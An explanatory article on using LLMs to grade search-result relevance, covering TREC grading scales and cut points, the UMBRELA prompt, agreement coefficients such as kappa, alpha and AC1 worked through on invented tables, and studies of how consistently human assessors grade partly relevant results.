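# LLMs as judges of search result quality: agreement with human raters on borderline results

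## What does it mean to judge a search result, and where are the boundaries?

To find out whether one search engine ranks documents better than another, someone has to look at individual results and record how well each one answers the query. This record is called a relevance label. People have produced these labels since the 1950s, and large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce many of them. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Microsoft's search engine Bing has relied on LLMs, alongside expert human labelers, for most of its offline measurements since late 2022.

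An LLM judge is an LLM prompted to grade search results, and a human rater is a person who grades them. The two often give the same result different grades. Results that only partly help the searcher seem likely to cause most of this disagreement, but testing that requires knowing exactly where one grade ends and the next begins.

### The query and the need behind it

A good result satisfies the searcher's information need, which is what they want to know. The query is only a short and incomplete expression of that need. The textbook chapter *Evaluation in information retrieval* (2009) gives the example of someone who wonders whether red wine lowers the risk of a heart attack more than white wine does, and types the words wine, red, white, heart, attack and effective. A document can contain all six words and still not address the question. And someone who types "python" may want to read about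 the snake or the programming language.

Some evaluation campaigns settle such doubts with written criteria. The best known is TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, which the US standards institute NIST has run since 1992. Sanderson (2010) explains in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* that in TREC's early years each query came with a one-sentence description of the need and a longer narrative about which documents would count as relevant. For the query "hubble telescope achievements", the narrative limited the need to scientific achievements, so a page that dealt only with the telescope's faults and repairs did not count.

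In the TREC Deep Learning track, by contrast, assessors received the query and a grading scale and relied on their own understanding for the rest, according to *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024). Two careful assessors could therefore grade results for the same query against different needs. Many studies of LLM judges use labels from this evaluation, which ran from 2019 to 2023.

### Where the labels come from

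Researchers compare search systems on a test collection, which consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of queries, and labels that grade how relevant documents are to each query. They run every system on the same queries, look up the labels of the results each system returned, and compute a score. Only the labels are hard to get. For example, the passage collection for the last three years of the Deep Learning track holds 138 million passages, too many to grade for even one query.

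Pooling keeps the work manageable by having assessors grade only results that at least one of several competing systems ranked near the top. In the track's first year, the pool held the top ten results from every system (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020, *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track*). Assessors then graded another hundred results that a classifier had picked as most likely to be relevant, and continued where they kept finding relevant results. Because software had already picked most of the graded results as promising, they are far from a random sample of the collection and are likely to include many near misses.

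Several kinds of people grade search results. The survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) reports that most of NIST's trained assessors have been retired intelligence analysts, and stresses that each label is one person's opinion. Crowd workers, who are cheaper, labeled MS MARCO, the Microsoft dataset on which the Deep Learning track builds. Each worker read a real Bing query and up to ten passages, wrote an answer if the passages allowed one, and marked the passages that had helped. This took two and a half minutes on average, according to *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025). The marks carry no grades, and an unmarked passage may still be good.

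Search companies can also infer labels from clicks, which cost almost nothing but are noisy and biased. In *Judging the Judges*, Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025) count LLMs as a fourth source of labels, after professional assessors, crowd workers and clicks. LLMs are attractive because they are fast and cheap. Thomas and colleagues report that at Bing, GPT-4 labels cost a twentieth as much as typical crowd workers' labels and came ten times as fast, while labels from Microsoft's own employees cost eight times as much as the crowd workers'.

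The person who needed the information is the best judge of the results, and researchers call that person's grades "gold" labels. Early TREC came close to this, since its organizers tried to have the person who wrote each query grade the results. In TREC's Deep Learning track, most queries came from Bing users, so the NIST assessors had to guess what somebody else wanted, just as a crowd worker or an LLM would.

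### Four grades and three boundaries

The track's passage task, in which systems retrieve short extracts instead of whole documents, uses this scale:

| Grade | Official name | What it means | Counts as relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant | The passage is about something else. | No |
| 1 | Related | The passage is on the subject, but a reader will not find an answer in it. | No |
| 2 | Highly relevant | There is an answer, but it is somewhat unclear or sits among other material. | Yes |
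| 3 | Perfectly relevant | The passage deals only with the question and answers it exactly. | Yes |

Grades 0 and 1 differ in whether the passage is on the query's subject, grades 1 and 2 in whether it contains an answer, and grades 2 and 3 in how clean and direct that answer is. The step from 1 ("related") to 2 ("highly relevant") is larger than the official names suggest, and a passage with half an answer fits neither definition well. Grade 1 is for passages that do not answer the query. Grade 2 is for passages with "some answer", but the shortcomings its definition lists are lack of clarity and surrounding clutter, not incompleteness.

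Many measures of search quality require a yes-or-no judgment, so researchers split the grading scale at a cut point. The passage task puts the cut between 1 and 2, written 1|2, so grades 2 and 3 count as relevant and grade 1, "related but does not answer", falls just below the cut. But the track's main measure, nDCG, gives more credit for higher grades and for results nearer the top, and in 2019 a grade of 1 still earned one point.

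Many results lie near that line. Upadhyay and colleagues count 18,878 passages for 82 queries in the 2023 labels, with near-duplicates removed. Assessors gave grade 1 to 3,774 of them, more than they gave grades 2 and 3 combined (3,486). About three in ten passages got a 1 or a 2, the grades on either side of the cut point. Not all of these were hard to grade, since many passages with a 1 plainly contain no answer.

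The position of the cut is a convention that varies between evaluations. The same track also ranked whole documents, and there it cut at 0|1, so a grade of 1 counted as relevant. In 2023, each document received the highest grade of any of its graded passages. A passage graded 1 could therefore count as not relevant itself but make its document relevant. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) uses TREC's four grades and also counts 1 and above as relevant. In early TREC, any relevant piece, however small, made the whole document relevant.

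*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer scale, from 0 to 4, that tries to count partial satisfaction directly. It is used for long, many-sided requests, which the organizers break into sub-questions. A passage that covers one sub-question gets a 2, a passage that covers two or three gets a 3, and a passage that covers four or more gets a 4. A 2 on this scale therefore means something different from a 2 in the Deep Learning track, and a disagreement over whether a passage deserves a 2 also means something different.

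### One query, five passages

Take an invented query: *how long does it take to charge an e-bike battery*. Four invented passages fit the four grades without much argument.

| Grade | Passage | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "We charge your card when the order ships. Delivery takes three to five days." | It shares words with the query but has nothing to do with batteries. |
| 1 | "Store your e-bike battery at room temperature and never leave it empty for weeks. A good one survives several hundred charges." | It is about e-bike batteries, but a reader learns nothing about charging time. |
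| 2 | "The bike weighs 23 kilos and has five levels of assistance. Its battery, which needs around five hours on the mains, slides out of the frame. The saddle is firm." | The answer is there, buried in a product description and given for one model only. |
| 3 | "With the charger supplied, an empty e-bike battery takes about four to six hours to charge fully." | It contains the answer and nothing else. |

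A fifth passage, which I'll call the overnight passage, comes from a rider's forum post: "I plug the battery in when I get home from work and it's always full by morning." A reader can learn from it that charging takes no longer than a night, though it gives no specific charging time.

The grade depends largely on the need the judge has in mind. A judge who imagines a commuter wondering whether the bike will be ready tomorrow will give a 2, because the passage answers that question, if loosely. If the judge instead imagines a tourist deciding whether a lunch stop is long enough to recharge, the grade will be a 1, because "by morning" fits a battery that fills in two hours as well as one that takes ten. One sentence describing the need would settle the grade, and so would a small change to the passage. Adding "it only takes about five hours" would make it at least a 2, while replacing "it's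 always full by morning" with "it's become a habit" would make it a 1.

This small difference between the judges determines whether the passage counts as relevant if the cut is at 1|2, but has no effect if the cut is at 0|1, because both judges put the passage above that line. Whether a result is borderline therefore depends on the cut point.

### What an LLM judge does

The most widely available LLM judge is UMBRELA, which Upadhyay and colleagues released in 2024 as an open reproduction of the method that Thomas and colleagues had described at Bing. It consists of a fixed prompt, originally for OpenAI's model GPT-4o, and some software around it. TREC adopted it for its 2024 RAG track. Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, ran the same prompt on four other models, and *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) still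 uses the default configuration as its fixed point of comparison. One judgment goes like this:

1. The software pastes one query and one passage into the prompt. There are no worked examples and no description of the need, so the model has the same bare query that a Deep Learning assessor had.
2. The model gets the four grade definitions, in nearly the same words as the track's.
3. It also gets an extra rule about topic. A passage somewhat related to the topic earns a 1, one with something very important about the topic plus extra material earns a 2, and one that is only and entirely about the topic earns a 3. Anything else is a 0.
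4. The model has to consider the intent behind the search, measure how well the passage matches a likely intent, measure how trustworthy the passage is, and weigh these in a final score.
5. It outputs the final score, a whole number from 0 to 3, with no reasoning. The software reads off the number and stores it as the label.

Two of these steps go beyond the human assessors' scale. The extra rule in step 3 does not mention answering the query. Under that rule, the battery-care passage could get a 1 if the topic is charging time, but a 3 if the topic is e-bike batteries, because the passage is entirely about them. The definitions in step 2 allow only a 1. The prompt contains both standards but has no instructions for reconciling them.

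The prompt's other addition is trustworthiness, which it does not define and which the track's grades do not depend on. The overnight passage is an anecdote from an anonymous rider, so a model that follows step 4 could mark it down for a reason that is not in the assessor's scale. Because the model outputs only a number, a grade of 1 doesn't show whether it found no answer or found one and judged it untrustworthy. Bing's published prompt does have the model print its scores for match and trust next to the overall score.

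UMBRELA also uses a different scale from that published prompt, with four grades for passages instead of three for web pages. Perhaps more important, the best version of the prompt in Thomas and colleagues' TREC experiments included the description and narrative of the information need, and UMBRELA has no place for either. Its grades agree only to a fair degree with those of TREC's assessors, and some of the disagreement may arise because neither UMBRELA nor the assessors had a written statement of the need.

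### Yes or no, a grade, or a comparison

Grading on a scale is one of several ways to judge a result. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) defines the main alternatives. In binary judging, the judge sees a query and a document and returns 1 for relevant or 0 for not relevant. In graded judging, the judge returns a whole number from 0 to a maximum such as 3. Researchers can turn grades into binary labels by choosing a cut point, but they cannot recover the grades from binary labels.

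In pairwise judging, the judge sees a query with two documents and picks the more relevant one. The order of the documents can affect an LLM's choice, so Arabzadeh and Clarke show the model each pair in both orders. If the model picks the same document both times, that document wins. Otherwise the pair is a tie. A document's score is the number of comparisons it wins. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of documents, they sample fewer than seven comparisons per document instead of comparing every pair.

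The overnight passage is hard for a binary judge, who must call it relevant or not, and only a little easier for a graded judge, who must still choose between 1 and 2. A pairwise judge has less trouble, because the passage gives more information about charging time than the battery-care passage and less than the product description, which states five hours. The commuter and the tourist would probably agree on both comparisons. But the resulting order doesn't separate relevant passages from irrelevant ones, since some passages could win their comparisons even if every passage in the pool were as useless as the one about delivery times.

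## How is agreement measured, and what does a single number hide?

Suppose a human rater and an LLM judge each grade the same 200 query–passage pairs from 0 to 3. In this invented table, the rows are the human's grades and the columns are the LLM's.

| Human grade | LLM 0 | LLM 1 | LLM 2 | LLM 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 17 | 3 | 50 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 15 | 9 | 30 |
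| 3 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 13 | 20 |
| Total | 86 | 46 | 43 | 25 | 200 |

The two gave the same grade to 123 passages, the ones on the diagonal (75 + 20 + 15 + 13). Raw agreement is 123 out of 200, or 61.5%. This figure is easy to understand, but some of the agreement is luck. A program that gave every passage a 0 without reading them would still match the human rater half the time.

### Taking out chance

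Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, is the usual correction:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the two judges had graded independently, each keeping their own mix of grades. The human rater gave a 0 to 50% of the passages and the LLM to 43%, so by chance they would both give a 0 to 21.5% (0.50 × 0.43). The same multiplication for grades 1, 2 and 3 adds 5.75%, 3.2% and 1.25%, which brings p_e to 31.7%. Kappa is then (0.615 − 0.317) / (1 − 0.317) = 0.44, meaning the judges achieved 44% of the possible agreement beyond chance. The program that always answers 0 gets a kappa of exactly 0.

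### How far apart the grades are

Plain kappa counts a disagreement between grades 0 and 1 as heavily as one between 0 and 3. That seems harsh here, because 67 of the 77 disagreements are only one grade apart and the other ten are two apart. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version that gives partial credit for near misses and still corrects for chance.

With linear weights, the penalty for each disagreement is the number of grades between the two judges. The penalties in the table total 87 (67 + 2 × 10). If the judges had graded independently, the expected total would be 224. Weighted kappa is 1 − 87/224 = 0.61.

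Some researchers square the distance instead, which gives large gaps more weight, and this gives 0.76 for the same table. Neither choice of weights follows from the grade definitions. Linear weights count a disagreement between 0 and 1 the same as one between 1 and 2, though only the second step separates passages without an answer from passages with one.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

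alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average difference between grades given to the same item. D_e is the average difference between two grades drawn at random from the pool of all grades, no matter who gave them. Alpha works with any number of raters, even when some haven't graded every item.

The value of Krippendorff's alpha depends heavily on what counts as a difference. The nominal version counts every mismatch as 1. In the ordinal version, the distance between two grades depends on how many of the pooled grades lie between them, and the interval version squares the numerical gap. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) works through an example with four observers and twelve items in which alpha is 0.743 (nominal), 0.815 (ordinal) and 0.849 (interval). On the 200 pairs the spread is much wider, at 0.44, 0.75 and 0.76. An alpha of 0.75 may look far better than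 a kappa of 0.44 even when both describe the same grades.

### Which way the errors go

None of these coefficients shows whether the human rater or the LLM graded higher. Swapping the two in the table would turn 54 overratings into 54 underratings without changing any of the coefficients.

Two simpler measures show the direction of disagreement. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the overrate ratio as the share of items the LLM grades higher than the human rater does, and mean bias as the average of the LLM's grade minus the human grade. In the table, the LLM overrates 54 of 200 items, an overrate ratio of 27%, and underrates 11.5%. The overratings add up to 62 steps and the underratings to 25, so mean bias is (62 − 25) / 200, or about +0.19 of a grade.

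Mean bias can be close to zero for a bad judge because errors in opposite directions cancel. The overrate ratio is skewed because a passage with a human grade of 0 can't be underrated. Half the passages in the table have that grade, so even an unbiased judge would overrate more often than underrate. A fairer check uses only the 80 passages with a human grade of 1 or 2, where the LLM could err either way. The LLM overrated 29 of them and underrated 16, so the bottom of the scale doesn't fully explain its tendency to overrate in this table.

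The 80 passages with middle grades make up 40% of the sample but 58% of the disagreements (45 of 77). This alone doesn't show that partial answers are harder to grade, because a judge can err in either direction on a middle grade but in only one on a 0 or 3. A judge who slipped one grade up 15% of the time and one grade down 15% of the time, regardless of the passage, would get 30% of the middle grades wrong but only 15% of the 0s and 3s. The table's error rates, 56% for the middle grades and 27% for the ends, have about the same two-to-one ratio.

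### One table, three kappas

Kappa changes with the cut point used to split the scale into relevant and not relevant. The last column of this table shows AC1, another chance-corrected coefficient.

| Grades that count as relevant | Raw agreement | Agreement expected by chance (p_e in kappa) | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 82% | 50% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 and 3 | 84% | 58% | 0.62 | 0.73 |
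| 3 only | 90.5% | 80% | 0.53 | 0.88 |

The passage task usually counts grades 0 and 1 as not relevant and grades 2 and 3 as relevant. Only 32 of the 77 disagreements cross this cut, written 1|2. In 25 of them the LLM called a passage relevant and the human rater did not, and in seven the reverse was true. The other 45 disagreements, between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, no longer count, which is why kappa is 0.62 at this cut and only 0.44 on four grades. Yu and colleagues also got lower kappas on four grades than on yes-or-no labels for every model they tested.

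The linearly weighted kappa of 0.61 is an average of the three kappas in the table, with more weight given to cuts where more disagreement would be expected by chance. A respectable average can therefore hide weak agreement at one cut, and here it largely hides the weak agreement between 2 and 3.

That boundary has the highest raw agreement and the lowest kappa because grade 3 is rare. The human rater gave it to 10% of the passages and the LLM to 12.5%. Two judges who assigned 3s at random at those rates would agree on 80% of the passages, nearly always because neither gave a 3. The human and the LLM agreed on 90.5%, which is 10.5 of the 20 percentage points possible above chance, so kappa is 0.53.

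### Is kappa too strict when one label is rare?

In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, the statistician Kilem Gwet (2008) gives the example of two raters who classify 125 people as positive or negative. Both call the same 118 people positive, and they disagree on the other seven. Raw agreement is 94.4%, but Scott's pi, an older relative of kappa, is −0.03, slightly worse than chance.

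Gwet's diagnosis is that these coefficients overestimate luck. Kappa's p_e describes judges who grade every item independently of each other, whereas real judges are sure about most items and guess on a few. For two labels, Gwet's alternative coefficient, AC1, estimates luck in three steps:

1. Only a guess can produce a chance agreement, and a guess between two labels matches the other judge half the time.
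2. Nobody can observe how often judges guess, so Gwet approximates it with 4π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the two judges put in one category. This equals 1 when the labels split evenly and approaches 0 when nearly all of them are the same.
3. Half of that is the chance agreement, so p_e = 2π(1 − π). The rest of the formula is the same as kappa's.

When only grade 3 counts as relevant, π is 0.1125, p_e is 0.20, and AC1 is (0.905 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.88. With more than two categories, p_e is the sum of π(1 − π) over all categories, divided by the number of categories minus one. For the four grades, this gives an AC1 of 0.50.

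The choice of coefficient hardly matters when the labels are balanced, as the table's first row shows. In another balanced case, from the handbook chapter *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, two raters who agree on 75 of 100 subjects get a kappa of 0.51 and an AC1 of 0.50. But relevance labels are seldom balanced. In *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, Mohtadi and Demartini (2026) chose AC1 because they compared judges within small clusters of passages where one label often dominated.

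The case against AC1 is also strong. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that AC1's estimate of chance agreement, 2π(1 − π), is also the probability that two independent judges with the same share π of positive labels *disagree*. As one label becomes rarer, chance agreement becomes more likely, but AC1 subtracts less for it. In their example, two raters each call 90% of the cases positive and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible with those shares. AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11.

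The same problem occurs with the 200 pairs. If the LLM had assigned its 25 grades of 3 to pairs at random, kappa would be about 0 but AC1 would still be about 0.75, which makes the actual AC1 of 0.88 much less impressive.

Much of this dispute is about whether the rare label matters more than the common one. Gwet's two raters used the negative label seven times in total, never for the same person. Their 94.4% agreement is excellent if the negatives matter little, but if the task was to find them, the raters failed. Search evaluation is usually closer to the second case, because relevant results are scarce and a system's score depends on them. In the table, at least one judge gave a 3 to 32 passages, but both gave a 3 to only 13 of those. These counts show the disagreement most clearly, and a kappa of 0.53 reflects it better than an AC1 of 0.88.

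Another reason to keep reporting kappa is that it allows at least a rough comparison with decades of earlier studies. *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata* (Klein, 2018) also attributes part of kappa's popularity to statistical software that lacked the alternatives.

### What "moderate" and "substantial" mean

Papers often translate kappa into words, and most take them from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

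| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients into certain, probable, possible and doubtful cases of multiple sclerosis. Content analysis, the field alpha comes from, has a much stricter convention, under which values above 0.8 count as reliable and values between 0.67 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions.

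Agreement on the 200 pairs is "moderate" on four grades and "substantial" with linear weights or at the 1|2 cut. By the content analysts' convention, none of those kappas would support even a tentative conclusion. With only 200 pairs, a 95% confidence interval around the four-grade kappa runs from about 0.34 to 0.53, so agreement on four grades could also be "fair".

Vach and Gerke warn that labels such as "moderate" and "substantial" suit AC1 even less than kappa, because AC1 is usually higher. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a 2013 study that Gwet co-wrote, applies them to AC1. Agreement on the same set of psychiatric diagnoses is "moderate" by kappa (0.565) and "substantial" by AC1 (0.757).

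### Why kappas from different collections do not compare

With the scale cut at 1|2, the LLM from the worked table labels as relevant 86% of the passages that the human rater considers relevant (43 of 50) and 17% of those that the rater considers not relevant (25 of 150). We now keep these two rates fixed and change only the share of relevant passages. Mohtadi and Demartini give that share as 27% for the Deep Learning track's 2019 labels and 15% for its 2020 labels. The 5% in the last row is invented.

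| Relevant according to the human rater | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 84% | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 15% | 84% | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 5% | 83% | 0.28 | 0.79 |

The judge is equally good in all three rows, but its kappa falls from "substantial" to "fair" while its AC1 rises. A reader who saw the first two kappas in separate papers might conclude that the first paper's LLM was better or had a better prompt.

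The mix of grades can differ even within one evaluation. For a public challenge on LLM judging, Rahmani and colleagues used the same procedure to draw a development set and a test set, each of 25 queries, from the track's 2023 labels. Grades 2 and 3 make up 18% of the labels in the development set and 27% in the test set. A judge's kappa could therefore rise between development and test even if its grading did not improve.

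In practice the error rates would probably also shift, since near misses are harder to grade than obvious junk. Comparing two judges is much safer when both have graded the same passages against the same human labels. For comparisons across collections, the full table of counts is more useful than any coefficient because it shows the error rate for each human grade.

### Kendall's tau compares rankings of systems

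Many papers on LLM judges report both Kendall's tau and kappa, which are easy to confuse because both have a maximum of 1. Kappa measures how closely the LLM's labels agree with human labels. Rahmani and colleagues use tau to compare the ranking of search systems under human labels with their ranking under the LLM's labels.

If there are no ties, tau is the number of pairs of systems that both sets of labels put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, if human labels rank four systems A, B, C, D and the LLM's labels rank them A, C, B, D, five of the six pairs keep their order and one flips, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Identical orders give 1 and a complete reversal gives −1.

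The 200-pair table doesn't record which system returned which passage, so you can't compute tau from it. An LLM that overrates every system's results by about the same amount will have a poor kappa, but tau may still be 1. A handful of errors would barely lower kappa, but if they all favored one system, they could move that system above others with similar scores.

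## How far do people agree with one another on partly relevant results?

Whether a kappa of 0.5 (where 1 is perfect agreement) between an LLM judge and a human rater is weak depends on how closely two human raters agree. Most of the evidence on this comes from TREC's trained assessors, who sometimes give a different judgment when they rate the same result again.

### The same assessor and the same document, twice

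Document collections contain many near-copies, such as mirrored web pages or news stories that an agency reissued with small updates. TREC's assessors sometimes graded both copies for the same query. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, used these pairs to measure how consistent the assessors were. They searched eight years of TREC labels for pairs of documents with nearly identical wording, checked samples by hand, and counted how often the two copies had received different grades. They left out pairs in which both copies were irrelevant, because easy agreement on those would have made the assessors look more consistent.

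With yes-or-no labels, the assessors contradicted themselves on 15% to 19% of the pairs, depending on the collection. The rates were 19% and 24% on two web collections, wt10g and gov2, which had three grades: 0 (not relevant), 1 (partially relevant) and 2 (highly relevant).

| Grades of the two copies | Pairs in wt10g | Pairs in gov2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 271 | 2,142 |
| 1 and 2 | 39 | 634 |
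| 0 and 2 | 22 | 204 |
| 1 and 1 | 1,297 | 8,441 |
| 2 and 2 | 77 | 1,063 |

Most of the contradictions are between 0 and 1 (82% in wt10g and 72% in gov2), and Scholer and colleagues conclude that partially relevant documents need extra scrutiny. But grade 1 was also far more common than grade 2. Among pairs with at least one 1, the other copy got a different grade in 19% of cases in wt10g and 25% in gov2, compared with 44% in both collections for pairs with at least one 2. Part of this gap comes from the rarity of 2s, because giving a 2 to even a few documents that would usually get a 1 raises the disagreement rate for 2s considerably. Still, the counts show that partially relevant documents were numerous, not that assessors were least consistent on them.

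Fuller descriptions of the information need hardly made assessors more consistent. TREC's first hundred queries had descriptions two to three times as long as those of later queries, and assessors still contradicted themselves on 13% of pairs.

### Standards that drift

If these contradictions were only slips, they wouldn't depend on how much time passed between judging the two copies. *Relatively Relevant* (Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin, 2010) checks this using TREC's label files, which preserve the order in which assessors saw the documents. The table gives the average number of places between the two copies in that order.

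| Grades of the two copies | Distance in wt10g | Distance in gov2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same grade | 207 | 165 |
| 0 and 1 | 510 | 237 |
| 1 and 2 | 330 | 265 |
| 0 and 2 | 221 | 236 |

Contradictory pairs were further apart, so the assessors' idea of what counts as relevant seems to have shifted as they worked. In wt10g, this pattern appears for contradictions between neighboring grades but hardly at all for those between 0 and 2. This would fit a slowly shifting threshold that changed the grades of documents close to it, with occasional slips causing the other contradictions. The gov2 figures don't fit this explanation as well, because contradictions between 0 and 2 were as far apart as those between 0 and 1. Also, wt10g has only about two dozen pairs with a 0 and a 2, which is very few to base a conclusion on.

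Scholer and colleagues found two other influences. Assessors were more consistent when similar documents came between the duplicates, seemingly because these reminded them of their earlier decision. Assessors also seemed to repeat the grade they had just given. In gov2, they labeled 42% of the documents that came right after a relevant one as relevant, against 20% overall. This may be partly because relevant documents sit next to each other in the list, but the effect also appeared among duplicates with contradictory grades, where the content can't explain the change. Crowd workers are no more consistent, and Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) report in *The Crowd is Made of People* that their labels varied with fatigue, the time of day, and switching between tasks.

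### Two people, one document

*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) is the best-known study of disagreement between assessors. For each of 48 queries from TREC's fourth year, the person who wrote the query graded the documents first. Two other TREC assessors then graded a sample of up to 200 relevant and 200 irrelevant ones. Voorhees measured agreement by overlap, the number of documents both assessors called relevant divided by the number at least one did. Overlap with the person who wrote the query was 0.42 for one group of second assessors and 0.49 for the other. If two assessors each call 100 documents relevant and their overlap is 0.42, they have about 59 in common.

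Even these figures are too high for the full set of graded documents. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) reports that the sample held about 91% of the documents that the author had accepted but only 14% of the rejected ones, so it missed most of the documents that only the second assessor would have accepted. The estimated overlaps for the whole pool are lower, at 0.30 and 0.35.

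Data from TREC's sixth year allow a rough comparison of how much people disagree with themselves and with others. A team at the University of Waterloo had graded documents for the same queries, and its overlap with TREC's assessors was 0.33. Scholer and colleagues reported the share of duplicates labelled consistently, which is also an overlap, but between two labels from the same person. It was 0.84 for TREC's assessors and 0.92 for the Waterloo team. Each group was fairly consistent with itself but often disagreed with the other.

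The comparison uses only a few hundred duplicate pairs, and many of the consistent ones were close together in the list. Voorhees also counted Waterloo's "marginally relevant" documents as not relevant, while a TREC assessor may well have accepted them. But the gap is so wide that carelessness probably explains only a small part of the disagreement between people.

Judges' expertise also affects how much they agree. *Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared "gold" judges, who were experts and had written the queries, with "silver" judges, who were experts but hadn't written them, and "bronze" judges, who weren't experts and hadn't written them. Agreement between the three groups was low.

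This disagreement had little effect on how search systems compared. When Voorhees ranked the systems with different sets of labels, the mean Kendall's tau between the rankings was 0.938, according to NIST. If there were no ties, that means about 3% of the pairs of systems swapped places. Bailey and colleagues found small but consistent differences in scores and rankings, and warn that bronze judges may not be able to replace the experts.

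Sanderson and colleagues got a less reassuring result when they split one set of labels in half. They compared rankings based on the relevant documents assessors found early with rankings based on those found late, and tau was only 0.49, compared with an average of 0.75 for random halves. The assessors' standards may have drifted, or the gap may be due to the early and late documents coming from different parts of the web crawl.

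### The labels that LLM judges usually have to match

These older collections gave assessors a written description of the need, but the Deep Learning track did not. For *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had eight search researchers regrade passages from the track's first year, with two researchers for each of the 43 queries. The researchers had the official grade definitions but couldn't see the official grades. They graded every passage that had officially received a 1 or higher, along with a sample of the 0s.

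On yes-or-no labels, kappa between the researchers and the official assessors was 0.28 to 0.31. On four grades, Parry and colleagues compared all three sets of labels using Fleiss' kappa, a measure related to Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, and got 0.17 to 0.28. System rankings again changed little, with a tau of 0.90.

An LLM judge with a yes-or-no kappa of 0.3 on these passages would therefore match the official labels about as well as a search researcher. This is a much lower standard than the word "fair" suggests. It applies only to this mix of passages, which contains more near misses than the full set.

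The new grades were often lower than the official ones, with 1s becoming 0s and 2s becoming 1s. Of the 800 passages with an official 0, 13% got a higher grade, and about three quarters of those got a 1.

### How much of "relevant" was marginal

Documents labeled relevant on a yes-or-no scale can include many that are only partly relevant, especially in early TREC, where a single relevant sentence was enough. *Liberal relevance criteria of TREC* (Sormunen, 2002) describes a project that re-graded documents for 38 TREC queries on four levels. A marginal document only mentioned the topic and added nothing to the query's description. A fairly relevant one said more but was incomplete, and a highly relevant one covered the topic exhaustively.

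The new judges were six master's students. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques*, give the counts:

| New grade | TREC had said relevant | TREC had said irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 691 (25%) | 2,780 (94%) |
| Marginally relevant | 1,004 (36%) | 134 (5%) |
| Fairly relevant | 724 (26%) | 40 (1%) |
| Highly relevant | 353 (13%) | 11 (0.4%) |

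Sormunen's main finding, that about half of the relevant documents were marginal, counts only documents that the students accepted as relevant. Of all the documents that TREC had labeled relevant, the students judged 61% to be marginal or irrelevant. An LLM judge that required a real answer would reject many of these documents and disagree with TREC's labels, even if it understood every document correctly.

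Järvelin and Kekäläinen may be wrong to suggest that the students were somewhat stricter than TREC's assessors, because the students saw only about 5% of the documents that TREC had rejected. They accepted 185 of those. If the sample was typical, they would have accepted about 3,700 in the whole pool, far more than the 691 they rejected that TREC had accepted. Most of these disagreements would be between irrelevant and marginal.

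### Four auditors and three LLMs

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test collection built from 14,469 rules and other legal acts of Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts. Four of the court's auditors, who help curate these documents, graded results for 46 queries as 0 (irrelevant), 1 (partially relevant) or 2 (relevant). A partially relevant document was on the subject or a related one but didn't fully meet the searcher's need. Nobody told the auditors what the searchers wanted, and each was free to interpret the queries.

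The collection has 812 query-document pairs. On 54% of them, all the auditors who graded the pair gave the same grade. On 28% the grades were one step apart, and on the remaining 18% at least one auditor gave a 0 while another gave a 2.

Agreement was very uneven across the scale:

| Grade | Pairs where at least one auditor gave it | Pairs where all did | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, irrelevant | 645 | 360 | 56% |
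| 1, partially relevant | at least 236 | 11 | at most 5% |
| 2, relevant | 306 | 66 | 22% |

The auditors almost never agreed unanimously that a document was partially relevant. Even the count of 11 unanimous pairs may be too high, because the collection includes seven pairs that only one auditor graded. Unanimous agreement tends to be less common for middle grades anyway, and this grade was also the rarest of the three. But anyone who wants to test an LLM on partly relevant results still has hardly any on which the experts agree.

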